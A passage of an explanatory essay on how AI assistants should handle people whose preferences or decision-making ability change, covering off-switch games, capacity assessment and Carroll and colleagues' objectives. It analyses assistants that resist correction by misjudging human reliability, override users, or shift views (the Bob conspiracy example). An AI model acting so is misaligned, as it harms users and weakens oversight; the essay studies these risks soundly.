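The guarantees also require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play. Preferences can change in any pattern, but nothing the players do can affect them. A new baby that leaves Alice short of time could fit this condition, but her getting tired of salad because the assistant has ordered it every day for a month would not.

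### Preferences chosen in response to play

In an appendix, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider a game in which nature chooses each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. There are N possible preferences, where N is at least 3, but the human has only N − 1 signals to choose from. The assistant earns 1 if it identifies the current preference and 0 if it doesn't.

With hindsight, the players could earn an average of at least (N − 1)/N per round. At least one preference must come up in no more than 1/N of the rounds, so they could ignore it and give each of the others its own signal.

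During play, however, nature can work out how likely the players are to communicate each preference successfully. For any one signal, the assistant can give at most one preference a probability above one half. There are fewer signals than preferences, so at least one preference gets through no more than half the time. By choosing such a preference every round, nature limits the players to an expected reward of at most 1/2 per round. Their expected regret is therefore at least

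((N − 1)/N − 1/2) × T = (N − 2)/(2N) × T

With three preferences and two signals, this bound is T/6. Over 600 rounds, the best rules would have earned at least 400, while the players can expect at most 300. The average loss per round never shrinks. This bound measures regret against the full score of the best rules. If regret is measured against 63% of that score, as in the earlier guarantees, then by the same argument it still grows linearly when there are five or more preferences.

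This is an adversarial worst case. People's tastes don't ordinarily switch each day to whatever their assistant is least prepared for. Kanwal and Tran cite long-term studies in which people's personalities shifted over adulthood towards more self-control and a longer-term outlook. They also note that acting on a preference can change it. That would violate the condition that preferences are fixed in advance, but it wouldn't make Alice her assistant's opponent. The result rules out a guarantee that covers every way preferences could respond to play, but a guarantee might still be possible for some kinds of change, for example when people gradually get bored of what they are given.

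### When deferring pays

An assistant also has to decide when to let a fallible person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that can take an action immediately, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good, because the human will stop only bad actions. But if the robot is certain of the action's value, waiting is optimal only if the human never makes a mistake.

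*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game to two probabilities, one for the robot's belief and one for the human's reliability. Suppose an action is worth +10 to Alice with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and she judges it correctly with probability p. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If the assistant defers, it gains 10 when she allows a good action and loses 10 when she mistakenly allows a bad one, so deferring is worth

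0.6 × p × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − p) × 10 = 10p − 4

Deferring to Alice is worth more than acting, which is worth 2, only if p, the probability that she is right, is above 0.6. Deferring is worth 5 if she is right 90% of the time, but only 1.5 if she is right 55% of the time, in which case the assistant does better by acting.

The threshold of 0.6 equals the assistant's confidence that the action is good. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the assistant thinks the action is probably good, deferring is better than acting only if the person's chance of being right exceeds the assistant's confidence. An assistant that is 95% confident would defer only to someone who is right more than 95% of the time. Overconfidence about a fixed θ therefore makes an assistant less willing to let Alice overrule it, as well as slow to learn that she has changed.

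Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for when the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

benefit of deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty makes deferring more attractive. If a person's decisions don't depend on the action's value, S is zero and only the loss from being overruled remains. Someone who decides by coin toss overrules the robot half the time, so when μ is 2, deferring loses 1 point. The simpler example gives the same loss when p is 0.5.

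### Judgment that declines or is underestimated

In this example, an assistant should stop deferring to Alice if her reliability falls from 90% to 55%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. They add that the argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the person's ability to reason about the decision.

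In practice, the assistant has only an estimate of p. If Alice is right 90% of the time but the assistant puts it at 55%, it will act without asking and earn 2 instead of 5. If she is right 55% of the time but the assistant puts it at 90%, it will defer and earn 1.5 instead of 2. Overestimating her does more harm if she is right only 20% of the time, because deferring then earns −2 instead of 2. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a related objection by the AI researcher Ryan Carey, that a robot with the wrong assumptions about a human's rationality or values can resist correction even inside an assistance game.

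An assistant that underestimates Alice's ability to choose well may never find out, because if it acts without asking, it doesn't see what she would have decided. A change in her values can also cause the underestimate. If she comes to prefer burgers but the assistant is certain she prefers salad, it will count every burger she requests as a mistake on her part.

One response is to keep the assistant suitably uncertain about what the person wants. If it is only 51% confident that an action is good, it does better by deferring to anyone who is right more than 51% of the time. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

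Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until their models of people improve. They consider a robot that picks the θ that makes the human's past orders most probable, without using a prior over θ, and prove that it chooses the same actions even if it assumes the wrong level of human reliability. The proof rescales all the evidence by a single factor, so it applies when the robot has misjudged the person's reliability by a constant amount, but not when that reliability declined partway through the record.

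They also find that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can do worse than one that follows every order. For example, Alice's assistant might consider taste and health but overlook her wish to eat what her friends are eating. As a safeguard, the robot could obey the first ten orders and check whether its model, fitted to each order on its own, would have led it to the same action. If the actions often differ, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying.

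An assistant can also help the person judge better. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant that estimates a person's cognitive state and limits, and chooses which memory to remind them of. If reminding Alice why she started her diet raises her reliability from 55% to 70%, deferring becomes worth 3, which is better than either acting or deferring without the reminder.

The calculation also leaves out any value Alice places on making her own decisions. If having the choice is worth 1 point to her, deferring is better once p exceeds 0.5. If answering the question is a burden that subtracts 1 point, p has to exceed 0.7. Both adjustments could matter for someone who is ill and tires easily but still wants to decide things for herself.

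Deferring to a person with good judgment isn't always best, because the assistant may know something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person who reasons perfectly wants to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system, while the assistant knows which system the deletion code was written for. Old code merely fails on the new system, but new code crashes the old one. The best plan is for the assistant to run old code without asking and to ask before running new code. This plan scores 1.75 on average, compared with 1 if the assistant always asks. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less under the best policy.

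### Successive selves as several principals

An assistance game can also model a changing person by treating January's Alice and June's Alice as two principals. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different preferences. Each person demonstrates what they want, and the robot maximises some combination of their rewards, such as the sum or the reward of whoever is worst off.

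This gives people a reason to exaggerate. Someone who slightly prefers a cool room might demonstrate a strong preference for a freezing one so that the robot compromises on a cooler temperature. Fickinger and colleagues adapt a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show how hard this is to prevent. If people care much more about what the robot does later than about their own demonstrations, only two kinds of deterministic rule give everyone a best strategy regardless of what the others do. One restricts the robot to two possible outcomes, and the other lets a single person choose.

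Alice's earlier self might have a similar reason to exaggerate. Her January instruction may have been stricter than she wanted, because she expected to be tempted. Fickinger and colleagues find that people have less reason to mislead the robot when they have to live with the choices they demonstrate. This incentive wouldn't have restrained Alice, since she didn't have to give anything up in January to issue a strict instruction.

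But the comparison fits badly, mainly because past selves cannot act. Each principal in the game acts while the robot watches, whereas January's Alice has left only a record. If the assistant isn't sure whether her instruction covers a slice of birthday cake, it can ask only the present Alice, who wants the cake. Her earlier self can't explain what she meant or reconsider after hearing that her blood tests are now normal. The present Alice can also delete the instruction, and her earlier self can't object.

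The number of principals is also unclear. Two neighbours are two people however an engineer sets up the problem, but Alice could have one self per month or one per day. If January and June each count as one self, adding their scores leaves the assistant indifferent, just as pooling her meals did. If January counts as one self and each day of June counts as a separate self, burgers get a much higher total score.

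Alice's future preferences may also depend on how the assistant treats her now, whereas separate people exist whatever it does. Carroll and colleagues give this as a reason why combining preferences over time is harder than combining them across people. An assistant can avoid these problems by letting Alice's present self decide everything, since only she can currently give it orders. Gibbard's theorem allows that arrangement, but it equally allows giving all the authority to January's Alice.

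## Telling a change of mind from a loss of ability

An assistant that has to choose between Alice's instruction in January and her choices in June needs to know why they differ. If she has thought about her diet and changed her mind, the instruction may no longer matter to her. If she can no longer weigh the reasons behind it, the instruction may still be the better guide to what she wants. Most of the assistant's evidence is her choices, and it can learn little from them about which of these has happened.

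### A weaker preference or a less reliable chooser

From Alice's choices between two meals, we can estimate only the product of β and the gap between the meals' scores. This product equals the logarithm of the odds that she picks the higher-scoring meal. Suppose she picked salad over a burger at 88% of meals in January and at 62% in June. The product has then fallen from about 2 to about 0.5. Either she cares less and the gap has shrunk from 2 points to 0.5, or she chooses less reliably and β has fallen from 1 to 0.25.

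Both explanations predict the same orders, but the right way to help Alice depends on which one is true. Suppose the salad takes longer to arrive, and the wait lowers its value to her by 1 point. She is better off with the salad by 1 point if the gap before counting the wait is still 2, but better off with the burger by half a point if that gap is 0.5.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that collecting more choices between the same two meals cannot separate β from the gap. An even split between two options may mean they are about equally good, or that one is much better but the difference is hard to see.

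Watching Alice's other decisions helps a little in telling the two apart. If her β has fallen to a quarter of its old value in every decision, the log odds shrink in the same proportion whether she is choosing meals, films or phone contracts. If she has stopped worrying about her health, only decisions that affect her health should change. This test can fail, however, because depression can make someone care less about everything, and a failing memory may worsen complicated decisions long before simple ones.

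When a person chooses more reliably in some comparisons than in others, the ranking inferred from their choices can also be wrong. In an example adapted from Xing, Alice scores salad at 2, soup at 1 and a burger at 0. She picks salad over soup 60% of the time and salad over a burger 60% of the time, but she finds soup and burgers easy to compare, and picks soup 88% of the time. In every pairing, she usually picks the meal she scores higher. But if she faces each pairing 100 times, she picks soup 128 times and salad 120 times, so a single set of Bradley–Terry scores fitted to her choices ranks soup first.

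A complete reversal is easier to interpret because random error cannot be the whole explanation. If Alice goes from picking salad 88% of the time to 12%, even a β of 0 would leave her at 50%. Her values may have changed, she may wrongly believe that her doctor recommended burgers, or something may push her towards burgers every time. Xing's model represents such a push as a default that adds to the log odds regardless of the scores. If β times the gap is still 2 and the default is −4, the log odds are −2 and she picks salad 12% of the time, although she still prefers it. Horter and colleagues' method would give such choices less weight but would not count them as evidence that she prefers salad.

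### Why watching for longer doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the person's wants into behaviour and contains all of their skill, biases and mistakes. They assume that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further watching would reveal nothing new.

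Even then, every possible reward function fits the observed behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. Alice might order burgers because she loves them and chooses well, because she hates them and always chooses what she likes least, or because she wants nothing at all and orders them out of habit.

Favouring the simplest explanation does little to rule out absurd accounts of what Alice wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. The sensible account of Alice has a reward function that matches her real tastes and a planner that matches her real weaknesses. If both are negated, the resulting account is that she wants the opposite of what she really wants and is bad at getting it in exactly the way that reproduces her behaviour.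 This account needs only a slightly longer program, so simplicity hardly counts against it. Some absurd accounts, such as the one on which she wants exactly whatever she does, have programs close to the shortest possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is much longer than these, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects her in each situation. This claim is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a programming language that doesn't build in the right answer. They do not conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share assumptions about what counts as reasonable. An engineer has to supply these assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, because they can't be learned from behaviour alone, however much of it is observed.

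When a person changes, these assumptions can determine whether the assistant follows their earlier or later preferences. An engineer who assumes that values stay the same will treat every change in Alice's behaviour as a change in her ability to choose, which favours January's Alice. If the engineer fixes β instead, the same changes will be treated as new values, which favours June's Alice. Asking her which is right helps only if her answer is reliable, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgments of their own values vary even with the order of the questions.

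### Estimating values and mistakes together

With suitable assumptions, a program can simultaneously estimate what someone wants and how they go wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) did this for a simulated person walking through a small town to find lunch. The person could have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed noodle shop was open. They could also be impatient in a way that makes them reverse their plans, like someone who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

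In one test, the person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that allowed only random errors inferred that they preferred doughnuts. The researchers' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because on the trip there they took a long route that avoided the doughnut shop. Someone who simply liked doughnuts would have no reason to do that. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% said the person preferred the café.

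This shows how a record of behaviour can reveal a mistake, but the conclusion depends on what Evans and colleagues counted as a mistake. They treated the pull of a nearby doughnut as a bias and the preference from a distance as the real one. A defender of June's Alice could reject that assumption. Evans and colleagues also checked their model against ordinary people's intuitions, and those people were almost evenly divided.

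Robots can estimate a person's skill as well as their goal. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, had a robot assign a probability to each combination of goal and skill level, and update these probabilities as it watched the person. In simulations, its errors were on average about a hundred times smaller than those of a robot that made wrong assumptions about the person. But in their model, doubling both the strength of every preference and the amount of randomness leaves behaviour unchanged, so the robot can distinguish preference strength from randomness only as far as the researchers limit the possibilities it considers.

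Economists face the same problem with beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a person's behaviour isn't enough to determine both their preferences and their beliefs about what their actions will do, unless the researcher adds restrictions. The beliefs are easier to recover when the reward is known, as with a player whose only aim when serving is to win the game. An assistant is rarely that certain of what Alice wants.

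### People who are getting better at choosing

Some researchers have modelled people whose ability changes as they learn. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* simulated people finding their way around a five-by-five grid with two rewards and a hole. There were 25 possible goals, so an observer that knew nothing would give the true goal a probability of 4%. After watching 181 attempts by a learner, an observer that wrongly assumed the learner's behaviour was unchanging gave the true goal a probability barely above 4%. Observers that assumed the person was learning did much better, even when they were wrong about some details of how the person learned. In one set of tests, they gave the true goal a probability of at least 20% across a wide range of such errors.

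A small example from the same paper shows how a change in behaviour can be informative. Suppose two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random. An experienced person has no reason to favour either button, so their choices don't show which fruit they like. A learner who presses a button, gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) works out what an observer can learn from such a person in general. It considers two kinds of learner. The first kind's average loss from not always picking the best option shrinks towards zero. The second kind forms increasingly accurate estimates of how good each option is, but keeps choosing with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows what the paper proves an observer can recover, with an error per choice that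 shrinks over time.

| What the observer wants to know | Learner whose average loss shrinks to zero | Noisy learner whose estimates become accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Which option is best | Can recover | Conjectured |
| The choice probabilities that the true scores imply | Cannot recover in general | Conjectured |
| The full set of scores | Cannot recover in general | Can recover |

The successful learner reveals little beyond the best option. Ordering salad every day is the best choice whether everything else on the menu is terrible or exactly as good. An observer can predict the best option by copying the learner's last choice. The noisy learner's mistakes reveal more, because someone who occasionally picks soup but almost never a burger shows that soup is closer in value to salad. The observer can estimate the scores from how often the learner picks each option, although rarely chosen options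 make the estimates less accurate. The observer must also know β, so this method does not solve the problem of distinguishing a small gap between scores from low reliability.

Both kinds of learner improve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantees depend on this assumption, because they require the learner's average loss or average estimation error to shrink. Both could grow in someone with progressive dementia. An observer that expects improvement, or that discounts old data, would trust the latest choices most, even though the earliest ones may have been the most carefully considered.

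Comparable theory for a person in decline is hard to find. One of the closest attempts, *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (2025), simulates a person with dementia so that a robot can learn to help them. The simulation tracks whether the person is forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged at each step, and each condition affects the chances of the others. For example, anger makes forgetting more likely. The probabilities are deliberately simplified and describe dementia in general rather than particular kinds. They represent how well the person is coping, which is separate from whether their values have changed.

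### Tests with a known goal and response times

An observer can measure a person's reliability by giving them a goal the observer already knows. If Alice agrees to find the cheapest route on a map and keeps missing it, her errors can't come from a change in what she values. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tested this with simulated people, who each responded five times to each of four known goals. A β fitted to those 20 responses gave about the same accuracy as the true β. The paper also found that very unreliable people reveal more by comparing two options than by demonstrating what they want, so an assistant could switch to simple comparisons as someone's ability declines.

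A β estimated from a map-reading game may not apply to a decision about surgery. Alice may not try hard at a game, or she may read maps badly but still understand what an operation involves.

Another option is to measure the strength of preference directly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each answer has an average score and a spread around it. Doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every choice probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine their values. Adding fixed reference points for individual answers resolves this in simulation. An assistant could similarly ask Alice to rate salad on a scale with a clear description for each number, though this would work only if she still uses the scale as she did in January.

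Response times provide information without extra questions. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a model in which a person chooses an option once the evidence for it in their mind reaches a barrier. The evidence builds up faster when the gap between the two options' scores is larger, and the barrier is higher when the person is more cautious. Without the response times, the model is the same as Bradley–Terry.

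Suppose the gap and the barrier are both 1, which makes Alice pick salad 88% of the time. If the gap falls to 0.25, she picks it 62% of the time and takes on average 29% longer to choose than at first. If only the barrier falls to 0.25, she again picks it 62% of the time, but takes on average about a twelfth as long as at first. We could therefore tell from her speed whether she now cares less or is choosing too hastily. But an illness that slows the build-up of evidence would make her choices slower and less consistent, exactly as if she cared less.

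Real response times contain some of this information. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who had judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their responses took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, and its response time revealed a little. The effect of a given difference on people's choices also varied sixfold between participants. Anyone who assumed the same β for the whole group would have badly misjudged some of them, even on a task with a right answer.

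### How clinicians assess capacity

Clinicians assessing whether a patient can make a decision ask about the reasoning behind it. Most of the 23 instruments in the systematic review *Assessment of decisional capacity* draw on four abilities that Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum set out: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice.

If a woman with pneumonia refuses antibiotics, a doctor might check her understanding by asking her to explain in her own words what the drugs do and what is likely to happen without them. Appreciation means recognising that this applies to her. She might lack it if she can describe pneumonia accurately but insists that she isn't ill. Reasoning means comparing the options in light of what matters to her. She also has to express a choice, by speech or in some other way. A woman who says that she has had a long life, knows she may die and doesn't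 want to go back to hospital seems to have all four abilities, while one who makes the same choice because she thinks the tablets are poison may not.

The legal test in England and Wales is similar, but it lists retaining the information as a separate requirement and doesn't mention appreciation by name. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an assessor must start by assuming that the person has capacity, and must take all practicable steps to help them decide before concluding that they can't. A court decides the question on the balance of probabilities, so a lack of capacity has to be more likely than not.

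The Act adds that nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because they make an unwise decision. Preference learning can easily break this rule. Suppose an assistant learned in January that Alice prefers salad, and now lowers its estimate of her β each time she orders a burger. Its only evidence that she has become less able to choose is that her choices look bad by its estimate of her values. Because the Act says "merely", an unusual choice can still be a reason to look more closely. A careful relative would probably ask questions if Alice suddenly gave away her savings.

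In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the four abilities are normative assumptions. They express a view about what makes a decision someone's own, and experiments could not prove that view correct. But they are public, and a patient or her lawyer can challenge how a doctor has applied them, which is much harder to do with a β inside a program.

### How much assessors disagree

Clinicians who share the same criteria may still apply them differently. The same review found that the instruments differ in how they turn the four abilities into questions and scores. *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* notes that there is no standard procedure for these assessments, so the treating doctor decides, and doctors can differ widely. *Increasing participation of people with thought disorder in clinical research* also reports considerable variation when professionals rely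 on intuition, and recommends short structured tests, one of which takes five to ten minutes.

Even with a structured test, someone has to decide which results count as competent. In *Medical Decision-Making Incapacity among Newly Diagnosed Older Patients with Hematological Malignancy*, researchers used a structured interview to assess 114 older people about to have chemotherapy for blood cancer. They classed 28 (24.6%) as less than fully competent. Half of those 28 were only one level below full competence on a five-level scale, so counting that level as competent would have reduced the share to 12.3%.

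Paul (2024), in *Dementia Research*, argues that part of the difficulty is that the procedures for approving research require a yes or no answer about capacity, which varies by degree and depends on mood, trust and timing. Dementia also makes capacity fluctuate, so two doctors who see the same woman on Tuesday morning and Thursday evening might reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

A study can reduce this problem by having both assessors judge the same conversation. *Project DECIDE II*, a trial of advance care planning for people with dementia, plans to have dementia care managers assess whether people can consent to making an advance directive, and then have a doctor or psychotherapist judge recordings of those conversations. Any disagreement will come from the assessors, since the person's words will be the same.

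Using capacity tests more often doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people lose control over their care. In 2017, Norway made a lack of capacity an additional condition for treating people against their will. According to *Assessing decision-making capacity in clinical practice in Norway*, rates of involuntary care fell at first but then continued to rise, contrary to the law's purpose.

### Detecting decline from conversation

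An assistant that talks to someone every day could collect far more evidence than a doctor can in one appointment. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (Kang, Han et al., 2026) tests whether software can detect cognitive impairment from a conversation about shopping. It uses a screening exercise in which older people in Hong Kong tell an assessor how to move a figure around a supermarket, collect the ingredients for a dish and pay. Partway through, the assessor also asks for something from the bakery.

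Everyone has the same goal, so the exercise avoids confusing values with ability. A language model turns each transcript into a series of movements and purchases. The researchers then estimate a number much like β, which measures how reliably the person's moves serve the goal. Four more numbers describe how much effort each set of directions took, based on speaking time, the amount said, the number of exchanges and the length of pauses. One participant with mild cognitive impairment took a fairly normal route but spoke for an unusually long time over parts of it, which an analysis of the route alone would have missed.

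Kang and colleagues used data from 400 people and set 68 of them aside for testing. The five numbers alone were only modestly accurate, and the best results came from combining them with a language model's analysis of the person's words. Given one impaired and one unimpaired person, the best system ranked them correctly 75.6% of the time. The highest balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for impaired and unimpaired people, was 72.2%.

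This is too inaccurate for an assistant to rely on. Suppose it correctly classifies 72% of people in each group, and 100 of an assistant's 1,000 older users are impaired. It would flag 72 of them and miss 28. It would also flag 252 of the 900 unimpaired users, so only 72 of 324 flags, or 22%, would be correct.

Even a correct flag would not show that someone lacks capacity. The impaired group includes people with mild cognitive impairment, many of whom can make most of their own decisions. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* forbids concluding that someone lacks capacity merely because they have a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions about them. A flag could still prompt an assistant to explain things more slowly or suggest a check-up.

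The exercise compares people with each other on one occasion. An assistant with years of conversations could compare Alice with her own past, so it wouldn't mistake a lifelong habit of rambling for a symptom. But her conversations would rarely have a fixed goal. If she starts wandering around the shop, she may be confused, or she may have retired and have time to look.

### What each mistake costs

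An assistant or a doctor can make two mistakes about a person's ability to decide. They can override someone who is capable, or they can obey a choice that the person was unable to weigh. If the aim is to keep the expected cost as low as possible, they should override only when the probability that the person lacks capacity exceeds

cost of overriding a capable person / (cost of overriding a capable person + cost of obeying an unweighed choice)

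Suppose that refusing to order Alice's burger does 4 units of harm if she has capacity, because it insults her and ruins her evening. Ordering it does 1 unit of harm if she lacks capacity, because she eats one unhealthy meal that she couldn't properly consider. The assistant should then refuse only if it is more than 80% sure that she lacks capacity. The law's balance of probabilities corresponds to a threshold of 50%, which would be right if the two mistakes were equally harmful.

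If the woman who refuses antibiotics is capable and has decided that she would rather die than return to hospital, forcing treatment on her overrules a decision about how her life ends. When the stakes are this high, the formula should put the harm of wrongly overriding her above 4. If that harm is 36, the same as the harm of wrongly obeying her, the threshold is 50%. If it were left at 4, the threshold would fall to 10%, and a doctor who was 85% sure that she was capable would treat her against her will, which seems disturbing.

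Some people would also require more ability for riskier decisions, and Paul notes that the test of capacity may need to vary with risk. This is sensible if risky decisions are harder to understand, but not if "risky" just means that the doctor disagrees. In that case, a patient who accepts antibiotics without understanding them may never be tested, while one who refuses them for good reasons has to pass a strict test. The rule on unwise decisions would then protect very few people.

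When an assistant is unsure whether someone can weigh a decision, checking may be better than either obeying or overriding them. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 22% chance that Alice can't weigh a decision. Overriding her would do 4 units of harm if she can, and obeying her would do 6 if she can't. The expected harm is about 1.3 from obeying and 3.1 from overriding. Following an assessor who is right 80% of the time, whether or not Alice is capable, would reduce it to about 0.9. The assessment is therefore worth having only if the time, stress and embarrassment it causes Alice amount to less than about 0.4 units of harm. A few questions from a friend might meet that condition when a formal interview would not.

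These figures cover a single decision, but an assistant that misjudges the cause of a change will repeat its mistake in later ones. If it mistakes Alice's confusion for a new taste, it will learn to give her more of what she picks when confused. If it mistakes her new taste for confusion, it will keep enforcing the January instruction. She can complain in the second case, but the assistant may treat the complaint as further evidence of her decline.

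## Which self's preferences an assistant could maximize

Suppose an assistant never confused a change of mind with a loss of ability, and knew exactly what Alice wanted in January, what she wants in June, and what she would want after another year on either diet. It would still have to decide which of those preferences to serve. Carroll and colleagues study this choice by assuming that the assistant knows how the person would score every possible event and how its own actions would change those scores. They compare eight objectives the assistant could pursue. Each one either leads it to change people in ways they may not want or makes it too cautious to be much use.

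### A model in which the person can change

They call their model a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has a single reward function. A DR-MDP has many, and consists of five parts:

- the states of the world, such as Alice's weight and what is in her fridge
- the actions open to the assistant, such as ordering a salad or a burger
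- the cognitive states, θ, that the person could be in, such as Alice's outlook in January and her outlook in June
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next world state and cognitive state, given the current ones and the assistant's action
- a reward function for each cognitive state, which scores anything that could happen at a step

The transition rule covers both the world and the person, so eating a burger can change Alice's weight and how much she cares about her weight. The reward function for each cognitive state also scores steps when the person is in a different state. For example, in January Alice has a view about what she should eat in June, and the model includes that view even though she will feel differently by then.

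A policy is a rule for choosing actions. To find the best policy according to January's Alice, we score every step, including those in June, with her reward function and choose the policy with the highest expected total. If one policy is best according to every self the person could become, the assistant can follow it without favoring any of them. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. Both Alices want their food to arrive hot, so the choice between a fast courier and a slow one is unambiguous, but the choice of food is ambiguous because they want different meals.

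Someone has to decide which self's scores apply at each step, even if an engineer treats Alice's outlook as one more fact about the world and writes a single reward function that depends on it. Once they have decided, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he keeps or regains his natural outlook. The natural Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and showing the content at −100, while the conspiracy theorist scores them at −100 and 100. No policy is best according to both, because the natural Bob never wants to see this content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and the conspiracy theorist always wants to see it.

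One option is to let Bob score each step by his preferences at the time, then add up the scores. He starts with his natural outlook, so the first piece of content scores −100 and each later piece scores 100.

| Number of steps | Total if the system never shows the content | Total if it always shows the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Mixing the two actions never yields more than the larger of these totals. The best policy leaves Bob alone when there are one or two steps, but with three or more it immediately turns him into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him that way.

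Carroll and colleagues use a second example, with the same numbers, to answer an objection many people would raise, that the influenced Bob's scores shouldn't count because the system produced them. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores it at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Someone who sides with the natural Bob may well side with the energised Diana. No rule based only on the numbers can support both choices, so the designer has to judge which changes are good for people.

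### The poet who gets his wish

Scoring every step with the person's initial reward function would protect the natural Bob, but it can go badly for other people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike that life.

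An assistant that serves the initial, ambitious Derek will push him into poetry and keep him there. The later Derek scores each further step as a poet at −10, so 50 steps would add up to −500. The assistant counts only the initial Derek's scores, so it would do the same even if the later Derek scored each step at −1,000.

The result also depends on who the person was when the system learned their preferences. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist, the assistant would keep showing him conspiracy content and would try to restore his beliefs if he began to doubt them. Periodic retraining might not help, because Bob could sincerely ask for more of the same each time.

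*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates a related process across whole populations. Each user has an assistant with its own model of their values. At every step, the assistant's model and the user's current values each move part of the way towards the other. Friends, chance and what works in their circumstances also influence users.

An assistant with an outdated model of someone's values could hold that person back. Suppose Alice's circumstances have changed, and at each step experience closes 10% of the gap between her values and the ones that would now suit her. If her assistant's model never updates, and the assistant closes 30% of the gap back to her January values at each step, she settles a quarter of the way from her January values to the new ones. If the model keeps updating and her circumstances stop changing, she eventually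 reaches the new values. Tomašev and colleagues similarly find that assistants with a fixed pull can trap people in values that no longer suit them, and that a more adaptive approach may be better. However, their model assumes that each environment has a best set of values, and they use no data from real users.

### The eight objectives

In the table below, R(t; θ) is the score that the person in cognitive state θ gives to step t. Their initial state is θ₀, their state at step t is θₜ, and their final state is θ_H. Σ is the sum over all steps. Each row except the last gives a formula whose expected value the assistant maximises. The last row gives a test for policies to pass. ParetoUD is short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability.

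| Objective | Formula | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | It can pay to make people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Σ R(t; θ_H) | People often judge best in retrospect | Earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Σ R(t; θ₀) | If later changes don't count, the assistant should have no reason to cause them | It can hold people to old views, or make them miserable, as with Derek |
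| Natural-shifts reward | Σ over t and θ of P(θₜ = θ without the assistant) × R(t; θ) | People should be judged by the views they would have come to anyway | It gives up on helping people improve on those views, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(t; θₜ), using only policies under which the person changes just as they would without the assistant | With influence ruled out, each moment's self is a safe judge | It blocks welcome changes and may leave little to do |
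| Myopic reward | R(t; θₜ) for the current step alone | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change people | It can still change them, and it is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(t; θ*), for one chosen state θ* | One cognitive state is the right judge | Someone has to choose θ*, and serving it can move the person away from it |
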